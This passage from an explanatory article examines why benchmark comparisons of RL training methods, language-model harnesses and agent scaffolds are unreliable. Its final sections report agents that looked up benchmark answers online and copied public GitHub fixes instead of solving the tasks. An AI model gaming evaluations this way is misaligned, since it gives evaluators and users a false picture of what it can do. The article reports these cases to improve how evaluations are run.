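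This seems too harsh on FastCuRL and perhaps STILL-3. One of their figures compares the models' gains with the spread of single R1-Distill runs, but the gains are differences between ten-run averages, which vary much less. On the 2024 AIME, FastCuRL leads R1-Distill by 7.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4.3² + 4.8²) / √10 ≈ 2.0 points. Random word choice cannot easily explain a lead that large. A better reason for caution is that all ten runs use the same 30 problems, and 7.6 points is only about two of them. On the 2025 problems, FastCuRL's lead shrinks from 7.6 to 4.7 points and STILL-3's from 6.0 to 1.7, while DeepScaleR's stays at 8.0.

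The apparent size of an RL gain also depends on the baseline. Oat-Zero started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5-Math and raised its MATH500 score from 64.3 to 79.4, which is still 3.5 points below the 82.9 scored by Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Another RL model, Open Reasoner Zero, did beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six tests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more than other models, even with random rewards, and suggests that the model's pretraining data may have overlapped with the benchmarks.

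Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written solutions, gave larger and more consistent gains than RL. The comparison was unequal, however, because many of the fine-tuned models learned from solutions by larger reasoning models, while the RL models had only their own attempts and a checker. The study covers small open models from early 2025 and does not test RL at the scale that large developers use.

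### The token budget

Later work found that limits on how many tokens a model may write also make comparisons unequal. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) used physics and mathematics problems to compare 20 released RL models with the models they started from. Pass@1 is the share of answers that the model finishes within the limit, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. If a model finishes 60% of its answers and 70% of those are right, it scores 42%. If RL only teaches it to write less, so that it finishes 80% with the same 70% accuracy, it scores 56% without reasoning any better.

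When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the difference between RL models and their starting models. At the limits used in RL training, the 20 models gained an average of about 4.6 points on physics. Of this gain, 1.7 points came from finishing more often, 2.6 from being right more often, and 0.3 from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts.

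Yang's results partly agree with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Open-RS3 again showed no measurable gain on physics. But accuracy rose after RL in all 16 models whose starting model rarely ran out of tokens, by about 3 points on average. Gains this small are hard to detect on a 30-problem test.

A low token limit can also make an RL model look worse than it is. Three of the models scored below their starting models on physics with 16,000 tokens, but not at the higher limits they had trained with. Yang therefore recommends comparing an RL model with its starting model at or above the training limit. A test limit far above the training limit can also distort the comparison. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that RL under a fixed limit shortens a model's reasoning as a side effect, which improves accuracy within that limit but reduces the benefit of extra tokens at test time.

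### How many training runs a gain needs

The ten runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues repeat the test but not the training. A different training seed produces a different model, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs. The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the true difference. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With σ = 5 points, a gain of 2 points requires about 98 runs and a gain of 5 points about 16. *What Broke & Why* (2026) arrives at about 99 runs for a gain of 2 points at the variation it measured, and few if any papers train that many models.

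The number of runs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation, σ. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained its method and GRPO, a common RL algorithm, with three seeds each and averaged the scores over six mathematics tests and many answers per problem. The standard deviation was about half a point. The method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points with every seed, so three runs were enough. Against a stronger method, a related score differed by 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.1.

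In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), the choice of seed determined whether a variant of GRPO beat GRPO on AIME problems. The variant scored 8.6 against GRPO's 7.6 in the main experiment, but it trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds, so its average lead was about 0.1. On the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right, the variant led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, with the largest lead again coming from the main experiment's seed.

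A result can hold up despite variation between seeds. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that its method outperformed GRPO in all 48 combinations of model, seed and benchmark, but the size of the gain was much less certain. On the 2024 AIME, the gain ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points for one model and from 1.2 to 7.9 for another.

### What counts as equal training

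The simplest way to train methods equally is to give them identical settings, but this can favour one method. Musgrave and colleagues used a batch size of 32 for every loss. When they repeated the bird experiment with 256, most results hardly changed, but FastAP improved from one of the worst losses to about the level of the others. Settings also transfer poorly between datasets. Melis and colleagues' small LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 on WikiText-2 with the settings they had found on the Penn Treebank, and 69.1 after they tuned it on WikiText-2.

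Another definition is an equal tuning budget, measured in time or number of attempts. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, gives each model the same time limit but notes that the searches are not equally thorough. In six hours, a model that trains in 3 minutes gets 120 attempts and one that takes an hour gets 6. This comparison is sensible for a user who has six hours, but it is weaker evidence of which design is better. Time limits can also be enforced differently. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), two programs that choose and tune models automatically treated the limit as strict, while a third could run past it. The same number of attempts helps a method less if it has more hyperparameters to search.

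The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving every method a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily the same hyperparameters. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), for example, each method used its own preferred value for a setting that limits how far training can move the model. The new method led GRPO at all three learning rates tested. Over five seeds, it led by 5.5 points on each run's best score and by 7.6 on its final score. GRPO's scores fell more by the end of training, so using the best score helped it more.

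Comparing each method at its best has no clear end point, since more tuning can always raise a score a little. It can also make a baseline too strong. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) examines whether better ways of sampling answers can bring a model without RL up to the level of one with it. If researchers try many sampling methods and pick the best one for each budget, some will match the RL model by chance, so the paper's goal is a simple rule that works across budgets.

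None of these definitions helps if the methods start from different networks. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an AI agent tried to improve 20 published scientific baselines, 10 of which their authors had already tuned. With the same computing budget, the agent achieved only a small part of its gains when it was limited to tuning. On a benchmark of Mars images, the gain was 46.4 when the agent could change anything, including the pretrained network, and 4.3 when it could only tune. A paper that claims a better loss function or training method therefore has to start the baseline from the same network and tune both methods over the settings that matter to either, including batch size. If the claim is that a complete system is better, the networks can differ, but then the score is little evidence of which part of the system caused the improvement.

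## Language models: one benchmark name, several tests

Researchers usually test a finished language model without training it further, by giving it a public set of questions and counting the right answers. MMLU, one of the best-known sets, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options and one correct answer, which removes nearly all of the difficulties with positions and matching rules.

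The MMLU dataset contains only questions and answers. An evaluation harness, the software that presents a benchmark to a model, turns each question into a text prompt, gets the model's answer and decides whether it is right. Harnesses do this differently, but the results are all called "MMLU".

### One question in two harnesses

In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) use a school science question to explain the problem. It asks which material makes up most of Earth's core, and the options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz.

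Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, so a harness needs a way to turn those probabilities into a choice among options. It can let the model write an answer and check the text, or it can compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how two popular harnesses handled MMLU questions in early 2023: HELM, from Stanford University, and one from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Both first showed the model five solved examples, called shots, which make it more likely to answer in the expected form.

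| | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | names the subject | none |
| Line above the options | none | "Choices:" |
| What the harness looks at | the token the model would write next | the probability of each complete answer, such as "B. iron" |
| Correct if | that token is "B" | "B. iron" is the most probable of the four |

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "B. iron", and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.40 as the next token and "C" 0.30. HELM takes the more probable token and marks the answer right. EleutherAI's harness also counts the text after the letter. If the model would continue "B" with ". iron" 60% of the time and "C" with ". magma" 90% of the time, "B. iron" has a probability of 0.24 and "C. magma" 0.27, so the harness marks the same model wrong.

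MMLU's original program compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. If the most probable next token were "The", perhaps because the model was about to write a full sentence, HELM would mark the question wrong. The original program would still mark it right if the correct letter were more probable than the other three.

Models trained for conversation often answer in full sentences, and a harness that checks only for a single letter would mark these answers wrong even when they are correct. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) found that Claude 3 answered their standard prompt in sentences, so they added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

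### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard with EleutherAI's harness. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face then ran several models through all three programs:

| | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
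| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B loses 15 points under EleutherAI's harness, which scores the full text of each answer, and falls behind Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B gains seven points. Its score without the harness was barely above the 25 points expected from guessing, probably because it could not match letters to answer options. Scoring the full text tests its knowledge without requiring that match.

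Volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models on its leaderboard. It has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

Other benchmarks still have the same problem. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared three open models on five safety-related tests, and on every test, changing only the settings could reverse the ranking of two models. One of the tests was TruthfulQA, for which EleutherAI's harness and HELM score different candidate answers under the same name.

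Perplexity involves no questions or answer options, but it too has two definitions. It is e raised to the model's average log loss, which can be taken per token or per word. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, computed it for Llama-2-7B on one text and got 5.47 using tokens and 8.79 using words.

Scores from the same harness may not be comparable either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with HELM's published record. On one benchmark, the two runs selected different test examples, although they used the same procedure, because a data software update had changed the row order. On another, one model's published answers were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text.

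### Why "25-shot ARC-Challenge" is not one test

ARC-Challenge is the harder part of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Meta reported a score of 78.6 for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge". The Open LLM Leaderboard listed the same model at 60.2, also with 25 shots.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues trace the gap to two question formats. Meta used the multiple-choice form, in which the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. The leaderboard used the cloze form, which leaves the options out of the prompt. The harness inserts each option after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations.

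The cloze form needs a further choice, because long or unusual answers have low probabilities even when they are right. A harness can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. It can also use pointwise mutual information, which earlier measured how closely relations and entity types go together. Here it compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone:

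PMI = ln ( P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:") )

Suppose the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.04 and "magma" 0.03 after the question. Without a correction, it correctly answers "iron". If the probabilities without the question are 0.002 for "iron" and 0.0005 for "magma", the ratios are 20 and 60, so with PMI the model wrongly answers "magma". Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters also favours "magma", because it is the longer word. On other questions the corrections help. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question. They recommend PMI for three of their ten benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters slightly helped some models only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

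The form of the question can matter more than the difference between two models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores, and three sources disagree about how far Mistral 7B is ahead of the larger Llama 2 13B:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own report (no shots, apparently cloze) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 6.7 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (25 shots, cloze) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 0.6 |
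| OLMES (5 shots, multiple-choice) | 78.6 | 67.3 | 11.3 |

Each row comes from a single source that tested both models, so each is a fair comparison under its own protocol. A reader who took Mistral's score from the first row and Llama 2's from the second would conclude that Llama 2 was almost four points better.

Neither form suits every model. When Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested 15 models on ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight scored near chance in the multiple-choice form but above chance in the cloze form. Strong models score lower in the cloze form. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0 in that form and 93.7 in the multiple-choice form. The better form for a model can also change during training. One version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered multiple-choice MMLU questions at random until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. After that, it scored higher in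 the multiple-choice form than in the cloze form.

The proposed OLMES standard therefore tests each model in both forms and keeps the higher score. It fixes the remaining choices, including the wording of the prompt, the correction for each benchmark and five hand-picked examples. It also puts a space before each answer letter, because many models represent "A" and " A" as different tokens. Keeping the higher score means luck can raise results slightly, but every model gets the same two chances. The standard is for models that have not been trained to follow instructions, and it does not cover long written answers.

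### Twenty-six settings and four leaders

In *There Is No Neutral Harness* (August 2026), Parupudi studied how much of a ranking depends on such choices. He tested 12 open, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered the same 3,679 questions from ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a text.

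Each model answered the questions under 26 settings. Twenty-four of these asked the model to write an answer, combining six orders of the options with four prompt formats: plain letters, letters in parentheses, digits, and an explicit request for the answer's letter. The other two used the cloze form. Parupudi gave no solved examples and always took the model's most probable output, so the scores do not vary by chance.

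Robust accuracy here is the share of questions that a model gets right under all 26 settings. These results cover the four models that ranked first under at least one setting. The reference setting uses plain letters, the original order and written answers.

| | Reference setting | Lowest score | Highest score | Robust accuracy | Settings led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 | 3.7 | 16 |
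| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | 19.6 | 1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 | 21.5 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 12.2 | 1 |

Which of the two main leaders came first depended on the option labels. Gemma 4 31B won under all 12 settings with plain or parenthesized letters, by a median of 181.5 questions, and Qwen3 14B won under all six with digits, by a median of 98.5. Llama and Mixtral each won one of the cloze settings, by one question and three questions, so their order there means little. But Mixtral was eleventh of the 12 models under the reference setting, and Gemma fell to ninth and tenth under the cloze settings.

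Robust accuracy can only fall as a researcher adds settings, and it can never exceed a model's lowest score. Gemma's 3.7 is probably so low largely because of the cloze form, in which it scored close to the 25 points expected from random guessing. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues would not use that form for a model that does so much better when the options are shown. Parupudi concedes that a reader who rejects the cloze settings will see a smaller effect. Even then, the leading model would still change between letters and digits.

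The reason digits hurt Gemma is less clear. The model may have chosen worse answers, or written its answers in a form that the harness could not parse. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unparseable ones and left this to future work.

Parupudi also examined the gap between each model and the next one in the reference ranking. On average, 95.7% of the gap came from "fragile" questions, whose result changed with the setting for at least one of the two models. On the other questions, the two models were practically tied. This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it appears, because only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair. The models can differ on such a question only if one is right under all 26 settings and the other is wrong under all 26, which will rarely happen with neighbours in a ranking. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally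 good.

He also does not claim that the effects are as large for the leading commercial models, because outsiders cannot run them under controlled settings. Many of their developers do not provide token probabilities, which the cloze form requires. His results cover only four-option multiple-choice questions.

### Copied scores in model reports

A developer who copies a rival's MMLU score also copies these choices without knowing which ones were made. Türkoğlu examined 40 technical reports, drawn from 64 linked in a widely used library of model code, and found copied scores in 22. Mistral 7B's report is one of the eight whose developers reran every rival, so the first row of the ARC-Challenge table is a fair comparison. Only eight of the 40 included any evaluation by an outside party.

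*Rufus-Air*, a September 2026 report by Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, shows how to copy scores openly. They trained a model further and compared it with nine others. They ran three of the nine themselves and took the scores of the other six from public sources, in grey columns that they call reference points only. An appendix gives the source of every copied score and the rules for choosing it:

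- The developer's own documentation comes first.
- If it has no score, they use another developer's report or a public leaderboard, preferably one that tested several models in the same harness.
- A leaderboard run by the benchmark's owner overrides other reports.
- The version of the benchmark has to match theirs. They leave out a score that names no version, even if it is the developer's own.

The last rule changed the score used for Mistral's Small 4 model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. Mistral had reported 63.6 without naming the period covered, so Chang and colleagues instead used 57.9 from another company, which did name the period.

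The same model can also have different scores on the same benchmark, depending on the source. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B scores 92.92 on the 2025 AIME according to Red Hat AI, 90.36 according to NVIDIA and 89.48 according to Li Auto. The highest and lowest scores differ by about one of the contest's 30 problems. On Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 in NVIDIA's report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The owner changed 54 questions and the model that grades answers in February 2026, which may explain some of the gap. Rufus-Air scored 65.8, so it leads GPT-OSS-120B by about 20 points using the leaderboard score and 7.5 using NVIDIA's.

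These rules make the sources clear but do not standardize the evaluation protocol. The 14 scores listed for GPT-OSS-120B come from six sources. Chang and colleagues therefore describe the table as a comparison with publicly reported results rather than a comparison under a common setup.

Papers about ChatGPT often compared models on different amounts of data. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year and found this problem in 88. Researchers typically tested ChatGPT on a random sample and the other models on the full test. Another 101 papers had no comparison with an open model or an older method, leaving 23 with neither problem. Some samples had only 10 to 50 items. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points on 10 questions and 14 on 50. Balloccu and colleagues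 advise researchers who can only test on a sample to run every system on that sample.

### Why developers copy, and what a rerun can miss

A company may withdraw an old version of a closed model or keep the model private, so nobody else can rerun it. The company may also have tested a version that outsiders never had, as Mai and Liang note about the scores in the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers. Even when the model is available, the developer may not have published the prompts.

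Cost is another reason. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 published results and estimate that rerunning the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate excludes multiple runs of the same test, tests of agents, and models that reason at length, which would raise it by orders of magnitude. Readers often can't check how the published results were produced, either. On average across 31 sources and formats, only 23% of the records state the temperature.

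Rerunning models under a common setup can put a rival at a disadvantage. *dQwen3.5* (2026) retested four competing models and compared the results with the published scores. The median difference over 18 evaluations was about two points, but Dream-7B scored 44.5 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where its developers had reported 57.9. *dQwen3.5* used the same settings for every model, while Dream's own program generates or processes answers differently. Both numbers may be reproducible, but a table with only the lower one would make Dream look weaker than it is in normal use.

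Mai and Liang found a similar pattern for closed models when they ran 25 models on MMLU with prompts as uniform as possible. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points below their developers' figures. Of the 17 open models, 16 scored within two points of their developers' figures, and most were slightly higher. The closed models' developers may have chosen prompts that suited their models, or the common prompt may have suited those models badly. Mai and Liang could not test either explanation without the original prompts.

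Developers can also exploit the choice of prompt. According to Mai and Liang, a Google blog post compared the MMLU scores of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 under different prompting methods. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04 with a special method in which the model reasons before answering, while GPT-4's score came from ordinary five-shot prompting. With five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7, below the 86.4 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

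### Testing each model at its best

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that testing every model with the same prompt does not tell companies which model to choose, because companies adapt the prompt to the model they use. They used a program to optimize the prompt separately for each of five models on eight datasets. The rankings before and after had an average Kendall correlation of 0.23, so about four in ten pairs of models changed order. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place. However, they ran each optimization only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance, and they do not name the models.

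*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tests six models on seven benchmarks, using HELM's usual prompt and four alternatives. Taking the best prompt for each model changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1 to 76.3 with the usual prompt but trailed 78.4 to 80.6 with each model's best prompt. Both gaps are within the margin of error. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led 34.0 to 21.0 with the usual prompt but trailed 34.7 to 35.3 with the best ones, and the loss of a 13-point lead is too large to be chance.

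Asking models to reason step by step produced most of the gain. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 61.4 with a plain prompt and 66.2 with this request. Two programs that searched for better prompts reached only 66.3. On the medical test, the request raised Claude's score from 20.6 to 35.3, whereas o3 Mini reasons before answering even without it. A common prompt that allows every model to reason would therefore have removed most of the unfairness without tuning for individual models.

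Comparisons between language models also require equal tuning, as comparisons between training methods do. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a leaderboard for embedding models on which one developer chose the best prompt for its own model and the others kept the default. The rankings changed, although nobody had cheated. Even a setup shared by all models can be unfamiliar to one of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched its published scores, including one on the AIME, once testers gave it the message format and tools it had been trained with.

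Parupudi's figures allow a rough test of the idea. Ranking every model by its highest score among the 26 settings changes the order of only 3 of the 66 pairs of models from the reference setting, whereas a typical single setting reverses about 19 (29%). The reference setting was already close to the best one for most models, so much of the instability came from settings that suited some models badly. Gemma 4 31B leads by 4.6 points when each model has its best setting. That ranking is the useful one for someone who can choose the prompt, but anyone whose users will write their own prompts also needs to know that Gemma's score can fall much further than Qwen's.

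## AI agents: scores that belong to a model and its surroundings

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it finishes or reaches a limit. The code that runs the loop is the agent scaffold, which many papers call a harness. It supplies the tools and instructions and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, as well as the time allowed, the number of attempts, the computer and the grader.

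SWE-bench, one of the best-known agent benchmarks, consists of 2,294 problems reported in open-source software projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs the tests that came with the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that people screened for clarity. A harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired some faulty tasks and removed others, leaving 642.

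### One model in several scaffolds

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One of these, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
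| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold hardly changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which have little room to rise, but it changed Inkling's by 7.5 points. It also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

Older models depended more on the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6 to 53.6 with different scaffolds. The range for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is only 73.2 to 77.6, even though it covers two models.

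A strong model can still do badly in an unsuitable scaffold. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, 39 tasks in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a research paper and report the results:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own scaffold (Codex CLI, Claude Code) | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| OpenCode | 84.6 | 82.1 |
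| CORE-Agent | 51.3 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead in the first two rows and 49 points behind in the third, which uses a scaffold that researchers built for this benchmark. Reasoning settings also varied between rows, but GPT-5.4 scored between 92.3 and 97.4 in Codex CLI at every setting, so the settings cannot explain its 44-point drop. GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of the 26 failures in CORE-Agent, where the most common cause of failure was calculating the wrong quantity.

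### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), known as HAL, introduced a single evaluation harness to make such comparisons possible on a larger scale. The harness launches the agents, records every step and cost, and scores the results. The researchers used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which took 21,730 runs and about $40,000. In earlier work, they had found only two of the nine benchmarks on which anyone had tested at least four of these models with the same scaffold.

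HAL keeps the harness constant but lets the scaffold vary. Specialized scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

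In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason more did not improve its accuracy. Four of the nine benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so some of these results may be due to chance.

The HAL team also used a language model to search the agents' logs and found problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. A scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included some of the benchmark's own tasks among its worked examples. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded that scaffold.

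### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often affects long tasks more than the choice among leading models does. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
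| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The full scaffold retried failed commands and checked the model's work, and the minimal one did neither. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Dan and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the model explained 2.7% of the variation in which attempts succeeded and the scaffold explained 0.3%.

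The two studies calculate variance somewhat differently, but their choices of models and scaffolds probably matter more. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were almost tied on a public ranking and deliberately made one scaffold poor. Dan and colleagues compared three finished scaffolds and included a model that was clearly weaker than the other two. Neither ratio applies to agents in general. Zhang and colleagues also count six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but some of the leads are tiny. In the middle column, Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.5 points, or one success in 200 attempts.

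Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's data to work out how well a benchmark can rank models. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. If each model attempts nᵢ tasks in each of nₐ scaffolds,

reliability = M / (M + T/nᵢ + S/nₐ + E/(nᵢnₐ))

M is the variance between the models' overall abilities. T measures how much their relative strengths change from task to task, S measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but does not change S/nₐ. If M and S are equal, reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed 1/2, however many tasks are used. With three scaffolds, the limit is 3/4.

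Across HAL's nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings was between 0.15 and 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. The reliability of rankings of agents, meaning fixed combinations of model and scaffold, was between 0.94 and 0.99. The same data can therefore be good evidence about which agent is best but poor evidence about which model is best. The estimates for models are rough because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, a related measure of how similarly models rank under two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

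### Time limits and repeated attempts

Papers on software agents set very different limits on how long an agent can work on a task. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from changes to a program that serves language models, allowed 350 steps or 210 minutes.

Scores also depend on how evaluators treat runs that reach the time limit. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit. Dan and colleagues graded whatever patch existed at that point, and 65 of the 78 passed. If they had counted all 78 as failures, Gemini's score would have fallen from 94.9 to about 84.8.

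The number of attempts can make a larger difference. The agent in *SWE-agent* (2024), running GPT-4, solved 17.9% of a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks in one attempt (pass@1), and 32.7% when a task counted as solved if at least one of six attempts succeeded (pass@6). If every task had the same 17.9% chance of success on each attempt, pass@6 would be 1 − 0.821⁶ ≈ 69%. The measured figure is much lower because the agent tended to solve the same tasks each time.

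A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both had a pass@1 of 55% on SWE-Serve, but DeepSeek led 74% to 64% on pass@3 and Luna led 45% to 42% on pass^3. Someone who can check the results and try again would therefore prefer DeepSeek. Luna would be preferable if every attempt needs to succeed, though its three-point lead is small for a benchmark of 53 tasks.

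Even pass@1 varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a reported gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

### Memory and processing power

Since the agent runs programs while it works, its score also depends on the computer. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The engineers tried six setups, from strictly enforcing these amounts to removing all limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement.

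Raising the resources to about three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the computing setup fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the resources further increased the score by almost 4 points, as agents succeeded with methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages, which uses up a small computer's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

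The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

Scores also vary with the programming interface used to access the model. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many benchmarks, notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

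### Access to the answers, and changes to the grader

The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, so an agent with internet access may find a fix instead of writing one. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 on SWE-Bench Pro with open access and 73.0 once Cursor restricted the internet and hid the project's history of changes. Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0. Dan and colleagues found a loss of similar size. One leading model had copied fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Those 114 lost tasks are about 16 points on the 731-task benchmark.

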